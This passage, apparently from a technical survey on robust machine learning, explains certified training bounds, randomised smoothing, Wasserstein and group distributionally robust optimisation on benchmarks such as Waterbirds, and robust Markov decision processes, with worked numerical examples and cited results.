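
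In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several of these bounds, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3. IBP, the loosest bound, certified 86.8% of test images, compared with 75.4% for the CROWN-IBP bound when used throughout training, 70.2% for CROWN and 69.8% for Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

The optimiser seems to be the cause. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one has at least as high a certified accuracy. But gradient descent doesn't find that network, and they identify two properties of the loss that make it harder to find. Some bounds respond in a complicated way to small changes in the weights, and others jump. For example, if a ReLU's input ranges from −1.01 to 1, CROWN's lower line is 0. If a tiny change in the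 weights shifts the range to −1 to 1.01, the lower line becomes the input itself, which can be as low as −1. The gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect this change. Interval bounds change continuously, so the optimiser can improve them steadily.

This account fits the experiments well, though it has not led to an easy fix. Modifying a relaxation to improve one property often made another worse. The full CROWN-IBP method avoids the problem by moving from the tighter bound to plain intervals during training.

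### Combining attacks with bounds

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks but are very hard to certify, which is the opposite weakness to that of IBP networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested one on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. It had 88.2% clean accuracy and 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images within the time limit. Many of the predictions it could not certify may well be safe.

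The best recent methods for ReLU networks therefore train on a value between what an attack finds and what IBP can prove. SABR runs PGD and then propagates intervals through a small box around the result instead of through the whole norm ball. In the example, suppose the small box is a quarter as wide as the full one. The attack raises x₂ to 0.1, and the box that fits there has its centre at x₂ = 0.075 and a half-width of 0.025. The interval bound on the score is then 0.05, between the true minimum of 0.1 and the full IBP bound of −0.1. MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

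$$\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}$$

With the hinge loss and α = 0.25, this is 0.25 × 1.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.95, the same loss that SABR's bound of 0.05 gives.

These mixtures are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. After training, a verifier tries to certify each image by dividing the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are on or off and bounding each case separately. In the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers set a time limit, often about ten minutes per image, and count an image as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time.

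De Palma also used the hard-to-certify network as a teacher, training a student network with a mixture of attack and interval bounds, plus a term that pulled its internal features towards the teacher's. The student had 81.6% clean accuracy and 70.7% under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. Making the network certifiable lowered clean accuracy by about seven points and accuracy under attack by less than three.

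### Certified accuracy in 2026

Published scores are hard to compare because each method has many settings and researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with the same budget on the same seven-layer network. They looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy, since raising one usually lowers the other. They list two of these combinations for each method beside earlier results. The table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy, with clean accuracy first.

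| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At small radii, the newer methods are clearly better on both measures. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved since Gowal and colleagues reached 32% in 2018, and plain IBP still matches its successors. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that much of the reported progress came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned baselines. In their tests, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP at 8/255 shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13.

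The scores in the table are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on the test images, a common practice that they call problematic. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Results also vary by up to about half a point between repeated training runs, so most of the differences at 8/255 are too small to mean much.

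Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report slightly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. Their student copies the teacher's output probabilities rather than its features. On Tiny ImageNet they certify 28.19%, less than the carefully tuned MTL-IBP in the table. They also cite a much better result at 8/255 from SortNet, which certifies 40.39% with 54.84% clean accuracy. SortNet is a non-ReLU network whose architecture ensures that the output cannot change by more than the input does. At 2/255 it does less well, certifying 56.94%.

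With ordinary training, the seven-layer network has a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10. Certified training lowers this by about 11 points at 2/255 and more than 35 at 8/255. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher for 8/255 had 78.2% clean accuracy and 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, both higher than any certified ReLU network here. A developer who only wants to resist known attacks would do better with adversarial training at this radius.

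### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks too large for interval bounds or relaxations. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The developer trains a classifier on images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. To classify a new image, the system makes many noisy copies of it, classifies each and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, and the underlying classifier may still be easy to fool.

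Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the vote, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

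The formula works because moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. In this example, a move of 0.3 can lower the top answer's probability from 0.9 to about 0.75 at worst. A move of 0.64 could lower it to 0.5, where the runner-up might be equally likely. These bounds hold for any classifier, whatever the network's size or architecture.

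Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. If 900 out of 1,000 copies get the top answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above roughly 0.87, which certifies a radius of about 0.56 instead of 0.64. There is a chance of up to one in a thousand that the certificate is wrong because the sample was misleading. If p_A is above that bound, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

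Certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the largest radius the developer can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 1.23, and if all 10,000 agree, it rises only to about 1.60. The system must also evaluate the network repeatedly to make an ordinary prediction, which makes the method unsuitable for some applications, as Jovanović and colleagues note. An IBP-trained network needs one evaluation per prediction, and its certificates have no sampling error.

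More noise increases the certified radius for given probabilities, but it hides detail in the image, so accuracy falls. The radius is also a Euclidean distance, so it covers only small changes when every pixel changes at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A certified radius of 0.64 allows each value to change by just under 3/255. De Palma accordingly describes smoothing as most effective for Euclidean disturbances.

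### Replacing the Wasserstein constraint with a penalty

The certificates so far concern one input at a time. In 2018, Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi trained networks to limit the expected loss under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball. They charged the adversary for moving the data instead of setting a fixed limit. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give the general identity behind this approach:

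$$\sup_{Q:\,C(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of moving an input from x to x′, C(P, Q) is the Wasserstein distance computed with this cost in place of distance, and labels stay fixed. For any γ, the expression in braces is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, so the developer can fix γ and train on the inner supremum. This closely resembles PGD training, except that the search penalises distance instead of projecting the disturbance back into a ball.

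Suppose the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the slope of the loss changes by at most S for each unit that the input moves. The penalty subtracts curvature γ in every direction, so the penalised loss in the inner problem is strictly concave if γ > S. It then has a single peak, which gradient steps can find.

For example, suppose there is one training example and moving it by δ gives a loss of (1 + δ)², so S = 2. With γ = 4, the penalised loss is (1 + δ)² − 2δ², which peaks at 2 when δ = 1. The worst-case expected loss is therefore at most 4r + 2 for every budget r. At r = 0.5 the bound is 4, which the adversary reaches by moving the example by 1. At r = 0.08 the bound is 2.32, while the true worst case is 1.96. With γ = 1, the penalised loss grows without limit, so there is no bound.

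Ordinary ReLU networks fail the condition because their slopes jump, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth activation functions. Even then, S is hard to calculate for a deep network, and a safe estimate may be so large that the required γ permits only tiny disturbances. A developer who picks a smaller γ can still train this way, but the search may stop at a lower peak, so the resulting number is no longer a proven bound. The bound also applies to average loss, so it does not certify the prediction for any particular image.

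A bound calculated on training data may also fail for the population they came from. Birrell and Shen limit this error for exact solutions of the robust problem. If losses lie between 0 and β and there are n independent examples, the best achievable worst-case loss on the sample and the one for the population satisfy, in either direction,

$$\Pr\big[\text{difference}\ \ge\ 2D_n+t\big]\ \le\ e^{-2nt^2/\beta^2}$$

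where D_n measures how flexible the class of models is. With β = 1, 10,000 examples and t = 0.02, the probability is about 0.03%. Their results hold for a fixed budget r, which suits protection against attacks better than theories in which the budget shrinks as data accumulate. They also cover a softer version of PGD's norm ball, in which the adversary may leave the ball at a price. For a large network the main difficulty is D_n, which tends to zero under suitable conditions but may still be too large at realistic sample sizes for the guarantee to be useful.

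## Worst-group training under population shift

A model can fail after release even if nobody alters its inputs, because the mix of people or things it meets differs from the mix in its training data. A speech recogniser with high average accuracy may misunderstand most speakers with a rare accent, and its average will fall wherever that accent is common. To guard against this, a developer can let the adversary decide how much each training example counts:

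$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in U}\ \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

Here L_i(θ) is the loss on example i, and q is a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Average-case training sets every weight to 1/n. If U contained every possible list, the adversary would put all the weight on the single worst example, so the developer has to limit how far the weights can move. This approach is distributionally robust optimisation by reweighting. The adversary can only make existing examples more or less common, whereas in a Wasserstein ball it can move them to new positions.

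Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Researchers began to use sets of distributions close to the observed data in the 2010s.

### Two ways to limit the weights

A simple way to limit the adversary is to cap each weight at 1/(αn), where n is the number of examples. The adversary then does best by giving the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights sum to 1, because moving weight from a lower loss to a higher one always raises the weighted loss. The worst case is therefore the mean loss of the worst fraction α of the examples, also called the conditional value at risk. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 4.0, with a mean of 1.4. With α = 0.5, each weight can be at most 0.5, so the adversary puts half the weight on 4.0 and half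 on 1.0, for a worst case of 2.5.

This objective protects groups that the developer has not identified. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, a weighting that counts its members equally and ignores everyone else stays within the cap. The group's mean loss therefore cannot exceed the worst-fraction loss.

The other standard limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights:

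$$\mathrm{KL}(q)=\sum_i q_i\log(n\,q_i)$$

It is zero when all the weights are equal and log n when one example has all the weight. To find the worst case, suppose first that the adversary pays a price τ for each unit of divergence. Let p be the weights proportional to exp(L_i/τ). Rearranging gives

$$\sum_i q_iL_i-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q)=\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)-\tau\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

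The last sum is the KL divergence between q and p, which is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore chooses p, and what remains is a logarithm of an average of exponentials, often called the tilted loss. For a fixed limit r on the divergence, the developer minimises over the price as well:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q)\le r}\sum_i q_iL_i=\min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau r+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\}$$

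With τ = 1, the four losses above get weights of about 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.91, and the tilted loss is 2.71. Raising τ to 10 lowers the tilted loss to 1.52, close to the mean, while lowering τ to 0.1 raises it to 3.86, close to the maximum.

### Waterbirds

Both limits let the adversary treat every example separately. In group DRO, the developer sorts the training data into groups, and the adversary can change only how much each group counts. For any fixed model, the adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the highest mean loss, so training minimises that loss.

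Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on a data set they built, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto pictures of water or land, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The link between background and label is called a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not reliable elsewhere.

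Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report how an ordinarily trained network does on each group of test images:

| Group | Training images | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

Group DRO alternates between updating the group weights and updating the network:

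1. Compute the loss L_g of each group on some of its training images.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they again sum to 1.
4. Take an ordinary training step in which each group's loss counts in proportion to its weight.

Suppose two groups have equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 1. Multiplying each weight by the exponential of its group's loss gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.2 = 1.66, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.12 and 0.88. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They prove that it approaches the best solution when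 the loss is convex in the parameters, but the loss of a neural network is not.

### Why Group DRO needs regularisation

The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds test images, with the ordinary network first and Group DRO second.

| Regularisation | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% / 97.4% | 60.0% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 95.7% / 96.6% | 21.3% / 84.6% |
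| Stopping after one pass through the data | 93.8% / 93.2% | 6.7% / 86.0% |

With standard regularisation, both networks classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. If every training loss is close to zero, so is every weighted average of them, and the adversary cannot raise the loss much by reweighting the groups. A network that minimises the mean training loss then also minimises the worst group's training loss. But the network has partly memorised the small groups, so it fails on new images from them.

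Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brings no improvement in this situation, but it gained 17 points in their own Waterbirds experiment. This may be because the weights still affect training before the losses vanish. Their claim fits the other two data sets better. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the rare group was blond men. Both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction, the scores were 65.7% and 66.4%.

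A much stronger penalty on the network's parameters, 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds, stops the network from fitting every training image. It then has to make some errors, and the objective determines where. With ordinary training, the errors fell on the rarest images, and accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% even in the training data. Group DRO reached 97.5%, and most of this carried over to new images because the regularised network could not memorise so easily. Regularisation without the robust objective greatly lowered the worst group's accuracy, so both are needed.

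Networks still overfit small groups more than large ones. In the Group DRO network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

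Comparing the methods at the same regularisation strength exaggerates the benefit of Group DRO, because a developer using ordinary training would not choose a setting with 6.7% worst-group accuracy. With each method tuned separately, Group DRO still had much higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (91.4% against 63.7%), but its average accuracy was 3.5 points lower (93.5% against 97.0%).

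### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

This result depends on the choice of groups. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that if the adversary can reweight every example separately, DRO may return the same classifier as ordinary training. In their simplest theorem, each example has a loss of 1 if it is misclassified and 0 otherwise. The adversary moves weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and the worst-case error it can produce depends only on the total number of errors. As long as the adversary cannot reach an error rate of 100%, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error.

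For example, suppose classifier A is wrong on 4% of examples, all of them in a group that makes up 5% of the population. Classifier B is wrong on 5%, spread evenly across groups. The worst 5% of examples have an error rate of 80% under A and 100% under B, so A does better on the worst-fraction objective. But the error rate in the worst group is 80% under A and only 5% under B.

Developers train with smoother losses than error counts, and the theorems for these losses are less decisive. Hu and colleagues show that reweighting is then equivalent, in a certain sense, to ordinary training with a steeper loss. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for margin m, and a KL penalty with coefficient τ = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves 1 + e^(−m). For an example with a margin of −5, the loss rises from about 5 to about 149. This makes the classifier more sensitive to extreme examples,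 but not necessarily more robust to a changed population. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the robust solution can again make the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier.

Their remedy was to make the adversary reweight whole groups, as in Group DRO, but within a divergence limit. They compared the methods using linear models on 12 combinations of data set and grouping. In 11 of them, the group version had a lower worst-case error over the allowed group shifts than ordinary training. On the Adult data set, this error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Reweighting individual examples left the worst-case error at 30.4%.

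Real networks do not meet the conditions of the theorems exactly, so worst-fraction training can still change the results. Liu and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 64.4%, though average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 67.9% to 68.0%.

### Outliers

Reweighting by loss puts more weight on high-loss examples, whether the loss comes from a neglected group or an error in the data. If the example with a loss of 4.0 above is mislabelled, it gets 25% of the weight in average-case training, 50% under the worst-half objective, and 91% under the tilted loss with τ = 1.

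Group DRO limits the damage from a bad record because the record shares its group's weight with the rest of the group, but this gives little protection in small groups. When all the weight is on the 56 waterbirds on land, one mislabelled image among them gets 1/56 of the total, about 86 times its share in ordinary training.

Kuhn and colleagues point out that many estimators from robust statistics optimise for the best distribution in the set, whereas DRO optimises for the worst. In the example, the best half has a mean loss of 0.3 and excludes the suspicious record. A developer who expects bad records and a changed population needs both approaches, applied at different stages.

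Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat contamination and population shift as separate stages. An attacker first replaces a fraction ε of the training data, and the population then shifts away from the clean distribution. Their algorithm solves the robust problem while using a method from robust statistics to estimate the required averages from the corrupted data. The resulting error is at most proportional to √ε, so cutting the number of bad records to a quarter halves the bound. They chose a Wasserstein set partly because reweighting sets can amplify outliers, and they warn that adding outlier protection to a reweighting method could be counterproductive. Their proof covers models with a linear score and a convex loss of bounded slope. It does not extend to Group DRO on a neural network, where a developer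 still has to clean the small groups by other means.

### Training without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and these are often expensive or unavailable. Group DRO can tolerate some errors in the choice of groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Choosing these groups still required someone to suspect that something related to gender mattered.

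*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services whose operators do not know which group a user belongs to. Members of a minority are more likely to leave a service that works badly for them. The next model then has less data from them and may serve them even worse. In a simulation, two groups began equal in size and the model was equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations still started this process, and after 500 rounds of ordinary training one group had almost disappeared.

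To limit the loss of any group above a chosen size, the method considers changes in the weights of the training examples. It measures each change by the χ² divergence, the average of (nq_i − 1)², where n is the number of examples and q_i is the new weight of example i. Measuring the loss of a group with a tenth of the users amounts to giving its members ten times their usual weight and everyone else none, which is a divergence of 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. The theorem behind the method allows a divergence of up to 81 for such a group, so it is more cautious than necessary. In practice, the method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and, for the others, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds it.

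Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion with 1,000 survey responses from crowdworkers, who copied assigned tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. They used the answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight declines for the majority. This is encouraging, but the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for loan or admissions decisions, because the examples it emphasises may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

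Just Train Twice, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a first model's mistakes to infer which training examples to emphasise. The developer trains an ordinary network for a limited time, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy, including on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not.

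| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Worst-fraction loss | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice and the worst-fraction loss both emphasise difficult examples, but Just Train Twice chooses them once, while the worst-fraction method chooses again at every step. On Waterbirds, the worst-fraction selection kept switching between groups and at times included as little as 20% of the worst group. When Liu and colleagues updated Just Train Twice's list of difficult examples every ten passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%. They could not fully explain why a fixed list works better.

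The method still needs group labels to choose its settings. When the settings were tuned for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training in the table. It does not need many labels, however. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough for 86.9%, although half that number gave only 76.0%.

### Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

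If group labels are available, a developer could make the groups equally common. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding or reweighting data to balance the classes or groups matched the best specialised methods. These baselines also trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. However, discarding can remove most of the data, and equalising the four Waterbirds groups leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also concluded that group labels matter most for choosing between models and less during training, which agrees with the results of Just Train Twice.

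Sagawa and colleagues had got less favourable results from sampling each group equally often. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below Group DRO, but only 64.8% on MultiNLI, where Group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal weights are not always right, because some groups are harder than others. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the robust solution, but finding those weights requires solving the robust problem first.

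For neural networks, there may be no fixed group weights that make average-case training find the robust model. Suppose three candidate models have losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two groups. The second is the robust choice because it has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any fixed weights that sum to 1, one of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so average-case training never selects the second. The theoretical case for Group DRO is therefore sound, but its practical advantage over balancing seems small on the usual benchmarks.

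Training the whole network with Group DRO may also be unnecessary. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes retraining only the final linear layer of an ordinary network, on a small dataset with balanced groups. If this is sufficient, the network has already learned to recognise the bird, and only the last layer relies too heavily on the background. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the features on one part of the data and the final classifier on another, with a single setting for the size of the split. Nguyen reports that this compares favourably with Group DRO and Just Train Twice.

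### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied DRO to pre-training, fine-tuning and aligning language models, but its algorithms do not always fit the way developers train large networks. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the general methods lack the adaptive step sizes of Adam, a standard optimiser. Many also need the exact loss of a whole group, which requires a pass over all its data before each step. The paper also criticises the exponential form of the KL objective, which can produce enormous numbers when τ is small and, early in training, emphasises examples that the model has merely not learned yet.

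Feoktistov and colleagues' optimiser, ALSO, combines Adam with group weights that it updates from small batches. It penalises the weights' KL divergence from a chosen starting distribution so that they do not collapse onto one group. Alternating simple updates to the model and the weights can work badly even on easy problems, so ALSO extrapolates from the change between successive gradients. Feoktistov and colleagues prove convergence for smooth non-convex losses, a setting closer to neural networks than that of Group DRO's original guarantee. They report better results than ordinary training and earlier DRO methods on tasks including unbalanced data, tabular data and adversarial attacks.

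A better optimiser does not add groups that are missing from the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods for image classifiers when data were scarce and the spurious correlation was very strong in both the training and validation data. Automatic group-finding tools worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. The validation sets also had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. The standard Waterbirds benchmark avoids this problem because its validation set has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water backgrounds.

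In these tests, methods based on explaining the network's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds images altered just enough to change the model's answer, and it needs no group labels. However, developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training. Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already learned the spurious correlation, so their results are stronger evidence about repairing a biased model than about preventing the bias.

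Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model's stated uncertainty is reliable. A classifier can return a set of possible labels instead of one, with a threshold on its scores chosen so that the set contains the right label at a stated rate. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found that with one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of the worst group. Separate thresholds for each group closed most of the gap under every training method they tried, without changing the model. Robust training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, and so more informative, but only with separate thresholds.

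## Reinforcement learning with uncertain dynamics and opponents

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller learns by trial and error to take a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Developers often train the agent in a simulator that uses slightly wrong values for friction or the weight of a load, or against opponents who play differently from those it will meet later. The uncertainty set here contains the ways the environment or an opponent might respond.

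### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its states, the actions available in each state, the rewards r, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The highest expected total reward from state s is its value V(s), which satisfies the Bellman equation:

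$$V(s)=\max_a\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Planners usually have to estimate P from limited data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, replaced the single estimate with a set U(s, a) of plausible probabilities. The robust Bellman equation uses the worst member of each set:

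$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The estimated chance of success is 0.55, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. An ordinary planner uses the estimate and chooses the risky action, because its expected reward is 5.5. A robust planner uses the worst case, 0.3, which lowers the risky action's expected reward to 3, so it chooses the safe action. Its expected reward is then 0.5 lower than the ordinary planner's if the estimate is right, and 2 higher if the true chance is 0.3.

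When there are more than two outcomes, the adversary also has to choose which ones to make less likely. If it can move only a fixed amount of probability, it does the most damage by shifting that probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one, as *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. For example, if the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving 0.1 from the first to the last lowers the expected value from 6.8 to 5.8.

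A computer can solve either equation by starting with a guess for every value and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and ten actions, both versions needed about 150 passes, but the robust one took about twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took nearly five times as long, so the extra computing time isn't always negligible, although Nilim and El Ghaoui describe the robust version as having "practically no extra computing cost".

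Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. The uncertainty sets were confidence regions around estimated probabilities. At the 95% level, the robust policies earned about 15% less than the ordinary ones if the estimates were exactly right, but their worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. The worst-case comparison favours the robust policies because it uses the same uncertainty sets they were designed for.

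### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case separately for each state. This is valid if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in others. With 500 states and ten actions, each pass consists of 5,000 small minimisations instead of one large joint problem.

Without this assumption, even computing the worst-case reward of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this using tours of a network. Suppose the agent has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The adversary chooses the probabilities of travelling between towns, but its choices are linked because, for each town, the probabilities of arriving there must sum to 1. If the roads allow it, the adversary minimises the reward by sending the agent on a tour that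 visits every other town once before returning home. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

But rectangularity can make a policy too cautious, because it allows combinations of probabilities that cannot occur together. Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions. A rectangular adversary can assume no blue balls at the first step, so the chance that the ball is not green is only 1/3. At the second step it can assume 60 blue balls, so the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is also only 1/3. The worst-case chance of red is then 1/9. A robust planner would refuse to pay 1 for a ticket that pays 6 on red, although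 the ticket is worth 2 on average.

The equation above also lets the adversary choose separately for each action in a state. Suppose exactly one of two buttons works. The adversary can disable both, so no policy is guaranteed any chance of success. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps the choices for actions in the same state linked, so an agent that presses a button at random succeeds half the time.

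An agent that can remember the past might do better by trying one button and learning which works. Learning doesn't help if the adversary can choose again at every visit, as rectangularity allows. Iyengar considers this assumption reasonable for road traffic, which may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but less reasonable for a data network, where messages return much sooner. If the agent must always act the same way in the same state, it makes no difference whether the adversary chooses once or at every visit.

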